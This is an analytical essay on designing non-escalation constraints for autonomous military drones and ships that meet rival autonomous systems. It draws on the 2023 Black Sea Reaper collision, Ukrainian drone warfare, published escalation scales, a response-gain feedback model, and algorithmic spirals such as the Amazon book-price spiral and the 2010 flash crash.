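# Rules against escalation for autonomous agents that meet adversary agents

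## What happens when one automated system meets an adversary's?

Armed forces now use ships, aircraft and software that act for minutes or hours without a person approving each step. These systems meet the systems and crews of rival states. A rule against escalation limits what a system may do when this happens, so that a chance encounter does not become a fight its owner never chose.

In one well-documented encounter, two Russian Su-27 fighters met an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance drone, over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times, and at about 7:03 a.m. one of them struck its propeller. US forces then had to bring the drone down in the sea. Two days later the command released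 some of the drone's video, which U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release* (2023) describes. A fighter approaches from behind and passes overhead releasing fuel. The picture breaks up, but the propeller is still whole afterwards. A second pass comes closer. The feed then drops out for about 60 seconds, and when it returns the propeller is damaged.

Russia's Defence Ministry denied any contact with the drone. According to Meduza's *Russia's Defense Ministry denies collision* (2023), the ministry said that the fighters went up to identify an intruder heading for the Russian border and used no weapons, and that the drone crashed after an abrupt manoeuvre. ThePrint reported that the ministry also said the drone was flying with its transponders off inside a zone that Russia had declared for its war in Ukraine. The video is hard to reconcile with the claim of no contact, but it does not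 show whether the pilot meant to hit the drone. The US command saw "a lack of competence" in the episode, which fits a blunder better than an attack.

Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the fuel-dumping and the passes in front of the Reaper drone would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), the 1972 US-Soviet pact on the conduct of warships and military aircraft, if the drone had had a crew. The pact requires aircraft commanders to approach the other side's aircraft with the greatest caution, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). On Shugart's reading, the same flying broke no rule of the pact because the Reaper had nobody aboard. His longer study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), concludes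 that extending such rules to uncrewed aircraft probably would not have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to break them.

Wargames and surveys by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, summarised in an essay in the Australian defence journal The Forge, found that officers who lose a drone tend to retaliate less aggressively than officers who lose a crewed aircraft. The essay itself argues that commanders become bolder when losses matter less. Both may be right, because commanders could respond more mildly to each loss and still lose more drones. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from, Syrian missiles downed an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American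 Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike, cancelled it with less than an hour to go, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. But people chose every retaliatory step in both cases, and in 2019 Trump had time to change his mind.

### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

In Ukraine, uncrewed systems fight each other daily. Ukrainian forces used one type of interceptor drone to shoot down 1,200 Shaheds, which are Russian one-way attack drones, in a month, or about 40 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026). A German-Ukrainian interceptor shot down a jet-powered Russian drone for the first time in November, according to Euronews' *Un drone germano-ukrainien abat pour la première fois un drone russe* (2026). A Ukrainian brigade says its ground robot shot down another jet drone on 23 November, according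 to Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026), which also reports that a third of the jet drones evaded interception in October. A person may still be steering either machine in such a fight, so these figures don't show how many of the weapons were autonomous.

Speed and jamming both create pressure to remove human control. Faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026). Safronov reports in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (2026) that Ukraine has set up a large electronic warfare system in Kyiv to jam Shaheds that operators steer by radio. The obvious way to counter such jamming is to use drones that need no radio link.

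Russia appears to have built a fully autonomous attack drone. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its remains killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove that an AI system chose the final target, according to New York Times findings reported in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Experts believe these were the first deaths that Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop, wrote Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that the human operators "selected a target category, not a victim", because they programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks and then had no link to it in flight.

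If a manufacturer's account is right, autonomous Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in a one-off test near Bakhmut in about 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, said ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode that attacked any target in a set area. Piloted drones afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. The evidence that the killing was autonomous is that inspection and the company's word. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) also quotes a Ukrainian commander whose pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

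Navies have long used partly autonomous weapons. Shugart's study for CNAS lists the Aegis air defence system on warships, a mine that releases a homing torpedo, and the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can pick out its target with its own sensors. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reported that the United States and China both plan large fleets of uncrewed submarines, surface ships and aircraft for the Pacific.

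### Agents, constraints and hostile intent

States have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The important factor for escalation is how long a machine acts alone. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for some time without a person approving each one. This definition includes the Zaporizhzhia drone, as the investigators describe it, and a program that defends a computer network overnight, but excludes the Reaper because a crew controls it.

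An adversary agent is a rival's autonomous agent, whose aims conflict with one's own and whose programming one cannot inspect. The last condition is especially important. Shugart sorts the facts about a rival's uncrewed systems by whether an outsider can check them. An outsider can see a machine's position, speed, markings and sometimes its weapons, but not whether it is under remote control or what rule it follows when something comes too close.

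Designers can give an agent objectives and constraints. An objective is a result that the agent tries to achieve and can trade against other objectives. A constraint limits the means it may use, regardless of what the mission would gain by breaking it. Suppose a designer awards 12 points for a completed patrol and deducts 10 for firing first. An agent that maximises its score will fire first whenever that is the only way to complete the patrol, because it still gains 2 points. A constraint rules out firing first before the agent scores its options, so no reward can make the agent choose it. A non-escalation constraint limits an agent's conduct in an encounter in this way.

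Militaries already limit force through rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may shoot. These commonly allow self-defence against a hostile act (an attack) or hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack). A sensor can detect a hostile act such as a missile in flight, but judging hostile intent means inferring what someone will do next, and people get it wrong. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter, despite conflicting data, and killed all 290 people aboard.

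Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps between states, such as notification, communication or rules of conduct, that lower the risk of unwanted conflict without limiting weapons as such. Shugart counts four traditional kinds: exchanges of information, observers and inspections, "rules of the road" for military operations, and restraints on what forces do and how ready they are. States can also program a rule of the road into a machine. For example, two governments might agree on a minimum distance between their aircraft, and each could program its drones to keep it.

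### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a limit at least one side considers significant. It is deliberate when the side that crosses the limit does so knowingly. For example, Germany's leaders resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, hoping to strangle the British war economy and accepting the risk that the United States would join the war.

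Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as crossing a limit. Shugart's example is Germany's deliberate march through Belgium in 1914, which the German government did not anticipate Britain would treat as grounds for war.

Accidental escalation starts with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a collision. In August 1964 American forces in the Gulf of Tonkin, in bad weather and with false radar returns, perceived an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats that appears never to have happened. Direct American war against North Vietnam followed. The US defence secretary also seems to have misled Congress in order to widen the war, so some of the escalation was deliberate. Shugart calls Tonkin accidental in one note and "(somewhat) inadvertent" in another. Real crises mix the kinds of escalation, and the Black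 Sea encounter probably did too, since the pilots dumped fuel on purpose but the collision looks like a mistake.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats and rewards may dissuade a government from escalating deliberately. They do nothing about inadvertent escalation, because the government doesn't know it is crossing one of the other side's limits. It needs to learn where those limits are. The remedies for accidents are reliable equipment, distance, and a way to tell the other side that what happened was an accident. Constraints on a government's own machines can help with accidental and inadvertent escalation, but they cannot stop a rival who has decided to escalate.

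Analysts disagree about how much danger that leaves. "Truly inadvertent wars are rare", according to *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, and few have broken out without policymakers' authorization. Shugart accepts that few major wars have begun this way, but he worries that the past may be a poor guide to a clash between the United States and China, because missile warfare at sea rewards whoever attacks effectively first and AI may further shorten the time for decisions. The historical record also comes from a period when policymakers' authorization was hard to bypass. Machines that can fire without first getting human approval weaken that safeguard, though a local exchange of fire between two drones is still far short of a war.

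### "Defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war"

This order is an example from *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two scholars of military technology. A competent officer can act on it, although its two halves are in tension and it names no distance, speed or weapon. The officer knows roughly what the government wants, can tell a show of resolve from a provocation, and can set the guidance aside when it no longer fits the situation. A rule-based program has only its rules, and Horowitz and Scharre point out that it will follow them even when they no longer make sense. They also note that no commander can foresee every situation that forces in a contested area may face. Even if the system works as designed, sending it into a crisis commits the commander in advance to certain actions, including some that the commander would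 refuse at the time.

Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand broad guidance, but that is out of date. A current language model can interpret the order, list acts that it clearly forbids and identify those it leaves open. Only testing can show how reliably a model would keep to a sensible interpretation in a fast encounter, with bad data and an opponent trying to mislead it. Researchers have begun to study this in simulated crises. Some autonomous weapons, however, carry no system that could read an order. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, had a category of target and a computer to steer by. The human judgment against which these systems are compared is also uneven, as the Vincennes case shows.

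### Blue and Red

In a hypothetical case, two states, Blue and Red, both claim rights in a strait but are not at war. Blue's armed uncrewed ship is patrolling there when Red's armed uncrewed aircraft appears 20 kilometres away, flying towards it at 200 metres a second, and will be overhead in 100 seconds. Jamming has cut both machines' radio links, and neither can tell who is jamming them. Each has orders to defend itself and its state's claim, and not to start a war.

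Blue's ship can measure the aircraft's range, speed and course, but it cannot determine whether the aircraft was sent to observe, threaten or attack, or what the aircraft's program will do if the ship holds its course. Red's aircraft faces the same limits in assessing the ship. Either machine could turn away, carry on, signal with lights, or fire. Trying to learn more is also risky. If Blue's ship turns on its fire-control radar to get a better track, Red's aircraft will detect the kind of signal that often comes just before a missile.

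## What counts as escalation, and can a machine measure it?

With Red's aircraft 100 seconds away, Blue's ship can obey a rule against escalation only if it can tell which of its possible acts would escalate. Strategists have defined escalation in at least four ways: as a step up a ranked list of acts, as the crossing of a recognised limit, as an increase in the harm done, and as a change in what the other side believes is coming. Under all four, a missile attack on a city is escalation, but they often differ on whether using a radar, using a jammer or making a close pass is. A machine would also have to observe different things to apply each definition.

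### A ranked list of acts

The best-known list is the 44-rung "escalation ladder" that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published in *On Escalation* (1965). According to The Harvard Crimson (1965), it starts at an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. It passes six thresholds on the way to "spasm war", in which a state fires its whole arsenal. Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking about crises, not as a rigid template, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022).

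To apply such a list, a machine would match each act to a rung and compare that rung with the highest one already reached in the encounter. It can look up its own acts in a table, but it must recognise the adversary's acts before it can assign them a rung.

Kahn's ladder has few rungs for the low-level encounters a patrol would face. The historian Lawrence Freedman notes in Prospect that it offers almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at rung 15. That leaves 14 rungs for everything from a diplomatic quarrel to a conventional war, so an entire encounter between two drones circling each other might fall within one rung.

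*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, points out a deeper difficulty: a ladder presumes that both sides see the same rungs, put them in the same order and know which one they are on. Rivals may be on different rungs, and they can skip some, as *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) adds. American nuclear planners during the Cold War assumed that Soviet forces would respect Kahn's rungs, an assumption that *Herman Kahn* (Krepon, 2009) calls "badly mistaken".

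### A recognised limit

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies, argued in the 1960s that adversaries can settle on limits without negotiating if the limits are conspicuous, such as a river, a border or a ban on poison gas. Both sides can arrive at "no gas" on their own, whereas "a little gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Conspicuous limits suit a machine quite well because a sensor can usually check them, for example by detecting whether an aircraft has crossed a line on the map or a missile has left its launcher.

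The threshold definition, which Mazarr and colleagues take from a 2008 RAND study, is harder to apply because it also counts limits that only one side has in mind. A machine would need a list of the adversary's limits as well as its own, including any that the adversary has never announced. Some limits don't exist until someone crosses them. For example, American leaders may not know how they would respond to the destruction of a satellite until it happens. Blue and Red are in the early stages of a crisis. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) see some indication that these stages are the most volatile, because the parties often do not yet know each other's red lines.

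A side can also cross a limit gradually. Mazarr and colleagues cite General Douglas MacArthur's advance towards the Chinese border in late 1950, a series of moves that together brought China into the Korean War. A machine that checks each act separately would miss the cumulative change. If Red's aircraft closes from 1,000 metres to 200 in steps of 50, each step looks minor, so the ship must compare the current distance with the distance at the start. A RAND report describes how Russia, China and Iran have exploited the same weakness, using measures short of war to stretch American thresholds.

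### Harm done, and harm expected

Harm is the most physical of the four measures. A machine could count the dead and the damaged equipment, or predict both before it acts. But measuring harm misses threats, which do none, and harm is a poor guide to what governments treat as a turning point. The fire-bombing of Tokyo in March 1945 was about as destructive as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima that August, yet American and Japanese leaders regarded Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war.

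The last definition is based on the adversary's expectations. Johnson calls escalation "fundamentally psychological and perceptual". Kahn had a similar idea, and his theory went beyond his ladder. Krepon lists eight factors that Kahn used to judge the degree of escalation. They include the damage done and the precedents broken, but also the apparent closeness to all-out war and the threat "intended or perceived".

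A change in expectations can be written as a change in probability. Suppose Red's program starts with a 5 per cent chance that Blue's ship is about to fire. Suppose it also assumes that ships about to fire switch on a targeting radar 80 per cent of the time, and that other ships do so 10 per cent of the time. When the aircraft detects the radar, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

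By this definition, switching on the radar escalates by 25 percentage points. The arithmetic is easy, but Blue's ship needs three numbers from Red's program, which it cannot inspect. At best, it can estimate them from how Red's aircraft have behaved, but Red may have changed the program since.

### Vertical and horizontal escalation

Escalation can also be vertical or horizontal. Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense, for example through new kinds of weapons or targets, while horizontal escalation spreads it to new places. Blue would escalate vertically if its ship fired on the aircraft, and horizontally if it sent ships to harass Red's fishing fleet in another sea. Some changes fit neither type, such as a government widening its aims from keeping a strait open to overthrowing its rival.

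A machine can easily check whether its own acts spread a conflict, because it knows its position and can carry a map of where it may go. But it won't know what the rest of Blue's forces are doing. With its radio jammed, the ship could follow every rule in the strait while Blue opens a second confrontation 2,000 kilometres away, and Red would judge the ship's behaviour in light of both.

### Two attempts to put numbers on acts

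In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) scored escalation by simulated governments run by language models. They sorted 27 possible acts into six categories and gave each category a weight.

| Category | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 | Starting peace talks, disarming, negotiating a trade agreement |
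| Status quo | 0 | Waiting, sending a message |
| Posturing | 4 | Holding a military exercise, forming an alliance |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 | Sending a surveillance drone, public criticism, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
| Violent escalation | 28 | A blockade, a targeted attack, a full invasion |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 | A tactical nuclear strike, a full nuclear attack |

The weights follow the formula 2^x − 4, where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear use, so each increase in weight is twice the previous one. The team chose this formula because the move from conventional to nuclear weapons counts as a much bigger escalation than the move from non-violent acts to violence. A government's score for a turn is the sum of the weights of its acts.

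Rivera and colleagues based the weights on estimated harm to people, damage to international relations and the risk of retaliation, so each weight combines harm with a guess about the other side's reaction. The scale covers only vertical escalation, and it is coarse because a targeted attack and a full invasion both count 28. Since the score is the sum of the weights, fourteen offers of peace talks cancel out one invasion.

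Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adapted Kahn's ladder into 30 options, each with a numerical value, for simulated nuclear crises between language models. Complete surrender is −95, and returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions is 0. Formal protests are 3, large exercises 40, border incursions and reconnaissance flights 50, artillery exchanges and limited air strikes 60, and all-out conventional war 100. Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" is 125, a first tactical nuclear strike is 450, and strategic nuclear war is 1000. Each player chooses one option a turn, so the value represents the current level of conflict, not a running total.

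Payne also made some values depend on what has already happened. A threat to destroy the opponent's cities is worth 850, but it counts as only 350 when calculating who gains territory, until one side has used a nuclear weapon. This simple, hand-written rule addresses the complaint that a fixed list ignores context.

The two scales differ most where an autonomous patrol would use them. Moving from exercises to shooting multiplies the value by seven on the scale of Rivera and colleagues (from 4 to 28) but only by one and a half on Payne's (from 40 to 60). Crossing the nuclear threshold roughly doubles the value on Rivera and colleagues' scale but multiplies it by four and a half on Payne's. Both scales were reasonable choices for simulating national leaders, but they leave out much of what happens in a strait. Neither has an entry for switching on a targeting radar or jamming a radio link,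 and neither distinguishes between shooting down a drone and shooting down a piloted aircraft.

An invented two-day dispute shows how much depends on the weights. On Monday Blue sends three surveillance drones over Red's bases. On Tuesday Blue destroys a Red radar station with a missile and proposes peace talks. The second and third rows use invented weights for the six categories, one set with even steps and one with a large gap at the first use of violence. (Rivera and colleagues name linear and "firebreak" scoring as alternatives to their own.)

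| Scale | Monday | Tuesday | Verdict on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of Rivera and colleagues, added up | 36 | 26 | Calmer |
| Even steps (−1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4), added up | 6 | 2 | Calmer |
| Gap at violence (−1, 0, 1, 2, 100, 1000), added up | 6 | 99 | Worse |
| Payne's ladder, most severe act only | 50 | 60 | Worse |

Most people would call Tuesday worse, because Blue fired the first shot. Monday scores worse under the weights of Rivera and colleagues, because three drone flights outweigh one missile strike. Any weight above 38 for violence would make Tuesday score worse. The result also depends on how the numbers are combined. If Payne's values are added up, with −15 for the offer of talks, Monday scores 150 and Tuesday 45, so Tuesday again looks calmer.

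A score like this is useful for comparing simulations after they have ended. It would be dangerous as a limit on an armed machine, because an agent with a daily maximum score could launch a missile strike and stay under the maximum by flying fewer patrols.

### Seven hard cases in the strait

The next table applies the four definitions to things that Blue's ship or Red's aircraft might do. The numbers in the second column are the closest entries on the scales of Rivera and colleagues (R) and Payne (P).

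| Act | Ranked list | Recognised limit | Harm done | Other side's expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a targeting radar | No entry | Only if the sides treat it as one | None | Attack seems much likelier |
| Jamming | No entry; a cyberattack is closest (R 12) | Disputed | None directly, though a machine may crash | Attack seems likelier if jamming usually comes first |
| Shadowing at close range | Reconnaissance flight (P 50) | Yes, if there is an agreed minimum distance | None without a collision | Attack seems likelier as the gap closes |
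| Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft | Attack (R 28, P 60) | Yes, the first use of force | A machine, no lives | Varies between governments |
| Refusing to withdraw | Waiting (R 0) | Only after a deadline or ultimatum | None | Large change if the other side expected a withdrawal |
| Calling reinforcements | Posturing (R 4, P 40) | Only if they enter a closed area | None | A bigger fight seems likelier |
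| Retaliating in kind | Same level as the first act | Usually not, since it is already broken | As much again | Depends on whether it looks like the last blow |

The simpler definitions fail most badly on the targeting radar. Switching it on does no damage and appears on neither scale, yet it may be the act most likely to make Red's aircraft fire. A machine that measured escalation by harm would use the radar freely.

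Refusing to withdraw is hard to detect because the ship's behavior doesn't change, so a program that looks for new acts finds none. But if Red has announced that the strait is closed from noon, a ship holding the same course and speed at 12:01 is refusing to withdraw. The ship can take this into account only if someone has given its software the deadline.

Calling reinforcements raises the security dilemma from international relations, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure. Johnson stresses that rivals often cannot tell whether a weapon is there for defence or attack. Even moving forces away can be ambiguous. Mazarr and colleagues ask how China would interpret it if, during a crisis, the United States moved aircraft from vulnerable bases nearby to safer ones in the central Pacific. China might see it as an effort to calm things down or as preparation for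 war.

Retaliation in kind is sometimes, but not always, seen as escalation. After Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, neither side regarded the Allies' gas attacks as a significant further escalation. But North Vietnamese forces made extensive use of Laos and Cambodia before American forces began major operations there, and many people, including Americans, still saw the American operations as a significant escalation. The definitions also give different results for retaliation. If Blue and Red each shoot down one drone a day for a month, they stay on the same rung, but the total harm grows every day.

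### How governments rank the same acts

The published disagreement over what counts as escalation matters most for machines in the case of jamming. Mazarr and colleagues report that some Chinese military analysts favour crippling an opponent's computer networks and jamming its communications early in a conflict. These analysts believe this would give China the upper hand without provoking the opponent to escalate to war. The United States and Russia take the opposite view because their nuclear forces depend on some of the same networks. Russia's declared policy lists attacks on such systems among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The Chinese writings that the RAND team reviewed do not mention that an opponent might treat these early attacks as a provocation.

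This is evidence about what some analysts write, which may differ from what a Chinese commander would order. Still, it undermines the idea of a single shared ranking. If Red's designers rank jamming near the bottom of their list and Blue's designers rank it near the top, both machines could follow their own lists perfectly and Blue's machine would still classify Red's jamming as escalation.

Sometimes one side escalates without knowing it. During NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army in 1995, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. In the same campaign, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters, which it considered highly escalatory. American officers saw little political difference between a bomb from an F-117 and the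 same bomb from an F-16.

Governments' reactions to lost drones are just as hard to rank. Players in Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames retaliated more mildly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, which suggests that a good scale would score the two losses differently. Mazarr and colleagues also list casualties among the factors that make a rival more likely to escalate. Consistent with this, Trump said he cancelled the strike on Iran in 2019 because the expected deaths would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

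But Trump had first approved that strike, so the loss of a drone was nearly enough to start an exchange of fire. Four years later, the United States responded to the loss of its Reaper over the Black Sea with protests and a video. Neither loss killed anyone, but Iran had fired a missile on purpose, while the Black Sea collision looked like clumsy flying. American beliefs about intent probably mattered more than the value of the drones.

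Israel's reaction to the Iranian drone in 2018 is hardest to fit into a ranking. On the scale of Rivera and colleagues, sending a surveillance drone scores 12 and attacking something scores 28. Yet Israel responded to an intrusion with bombs, while the United States responded to the destruction of an expensive aircraft with cyberattacks. Israel was already in conflict with Iran over Syria and said the drone was armed. These circumstances may explain the difference, but a ranking of acts alone would leave them out.

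### Can a list of forbidden acts replace mind-reading?

These cases support the main objection to measuring escalation by machine. If escalation depends partly on how the opponent sees an act, nobody can measure it from the act alone. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that the risk "cannot be reduced to a single number" and instead offer policymakers 15 questions. A ship's sensors could help answer one or two of them, such as whether an act would cause casualties. They cannot show whether Red's leaders would lose power at home by backing down, or whether Red believes that Blue is preparing a wider attack. The RAND team designed the questions to support human judgement and does not claim that the answers predict escalation.

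A machine may not need to measure escalation if governments agree in advance on what it must not do. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement took this approach to warships and aircraft. An agent with a list of banned acts would check whether its radar is in targeting mode or whether it is within 500 metres of Red, and would not have to guess what Red thinks. Diplomats and officers would still have to judge which acts alarm the other side, but they would do so beforehand, when they have time to ask. Blue and Red could agree not to use jamming even if they disagreed about why it is dangerous.

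This reply seems right but incomplete, because someone has to write the list. Another RAND report says that US Army doctrine and manuals give no focused guidance on escalation risks, so programmers cannot copy a list from them. A list will also miss whatever its writers did not foresee, as NATO's planners did not foresee the reaction to the Tomahawk, and a rival who wants to cause trouble can choose actions that fall just outside the list.

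A ban also makes the forbidden act stronger evidence of an attack when it happens anyway. In the earlier example, ships with no plan to fire used their targeting radars 10 per cent of the time, and detecting one raised Red's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 to about 30 per cent. If Blue and Red agree to ban targeting radars in encounters, and innocent use falls to 1 per cent, detecting one raises the estimate to about 81 per cent. False scares become much rarer, but each one is more dangerous, including any caused by a software fault.

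## Why can two machines escalate when neither was built to?

Blue's ship and Red's aircraft both have orders not to start a war, and each might follow a sensible rule for responding to the other. The encounter can still escalate because each machine responds to the other's last response. Between the world wars, the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races in a similar way. In his equations, a state arms faster the more arms its rival has and slower the more its own arms cost, and old grievances add a constant amount to the rate.

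A simpler model is enough for two machines. It assumes that a single number can measure the strength of an act, which is generous given how much the available scales disagree. Each machine responds to the other's last act with a fixed response gain, which is the strength of its response divided by the strength of that act. With a gain of 1.1, every response is 10 per cent stronger than the act before it.

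If Blue's gain is b and Red's is r, a Red act of intensity x leads to a Blue response of bx, and Red answers that with rbx. Two responses therefore multiply the intensity by b × r, and after n such rounds it is

x × (b × r)^n.

The intensity grows if the product of the gains is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if the product is below 1. The next table shows the intensity after 20 responses, ten from each side, when it starts at 1.

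| Blue's gain | Red's gain | Product | Intensity after 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 6.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.1 |

Increases of 10 per cent compound, so 20 of them multiply the intensity by 6.7. On Rivera and colleagues' scale, an attack scores seven times as much as a military exercise, so two machines with gains of 1.1 would escalate from an exercise to an attack in 21 responses. On Payne's ladder, where the gap between the two is much smaller, they would need only five. If each response takes half a second, 21 responses take about ten seconds, and Blue and Red have 100 seconds.

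In the third row, Red always answers with less than it received, and the intensity still doubles. A rule such as "never answer with more than you received" therefore isn't enough against an opponent whose gain is above 1. To de-escalate an exchange with an opponent whose gain is 1.2, a machine needs a gain below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. But Blue cannot inspect Red's program, so Blue's designers have to guess Red's gain, estimate it from earlier encounters, or choose a gain for their own ship low enough to leave a wide margin. They could also cap the ship's responses.

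A false alarm can start the escalation. If a faulty sensor reports a missile and the ship responds, Red's aircraft then has a real act to respond to.

### The $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon accidentally drove their prices for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work from 1992, above $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted a spare copy, checked the page every day and worked out both sellers' rules, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

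The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's program cut its price to $134.97 in response. A spiral starting near those prices would have taken seven weeks to reach the peak.

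Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to undercut every other seller slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it added a margin. Profnath's program never set a price above bordeebook's, as a cautious designer might require, but this made almost no difference to the escalation. Neither program had a maximum price.

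The case is unusually easy to follow because the ratios were constant and Eisen could observe every step. It was also harmless, since nobody had to buy the book at $23.7 million. Two armed machines would probably have more complicated rules, and one of them might destroy the other after a few steps.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A faster spiral hit the American stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of their losses. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the start to an investor that wanted to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the level of a share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading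 volume, regardless of price or time.

Linking sales to volume normally stops a large seller from swamping the market, but that afternoon it had the opposite effect. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume. The selling program responded by selling faster.

This loop was one of several causes of the crash. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were already scarce when the sale, worth over $4 billion, began. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. Many firms stopped trading, which left so few buyers and sellers that some securities traded at prices Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* calls "absurd". American prosecutors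 later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that contributed to the crash, so part of the pressure may have been deliberate.

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that Waddell & Reed, the asset manager that the press had widely named as the seller, said it did not intend to disrupt the market.

A five-second pause helped to end the fall. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the futures, and when trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to rise. The regulators' joint report, published in October, made no specific recommendations, but the SEC had already approved a trial of longer halts. Under the trial, exchanges would stop trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Regulators later replaced these halts with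 bands that limit the prices at which shares can trade, backed by pauses.

### Pushing back harder without meaning to

Both market spirals came from rules that people had written into programs. Biased measurement can produce the same effect even when both sides try to match each other exactly. Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested this with six pairs of people in *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003). A motor pressed one person's finger with 0.25 newtons of force, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds. Each was told to use the same force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told.

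The force rose in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent a turn, which compounds to about a thirteenfold increase over eight turns. A second experiment, with 12 other people, suggests why. They pressed too hard when they tried to match the motor's push by pressing on their own finger, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick. Shergill and colleagues think the brain predicts the feeling that its own movement will cause and discounts it, so a self-made push feels about half as strong as the same push from outside. Each person in a pair could honestly believe that their own gain was 1 and that the other person was escalating.

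The escalation has a limit. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, repeated the exchange with 16 pairs separated by a curtain, starting at forces of up to 10 newtons. Strong pushes got weaker, and the exchanges settled at around 2 to 3 newtons. People working alone with a robot had returned too much force when the push was below 2 newtons and too little when it was above. Shergill and colleagues had started with weak forces and stopped before the force could level off.

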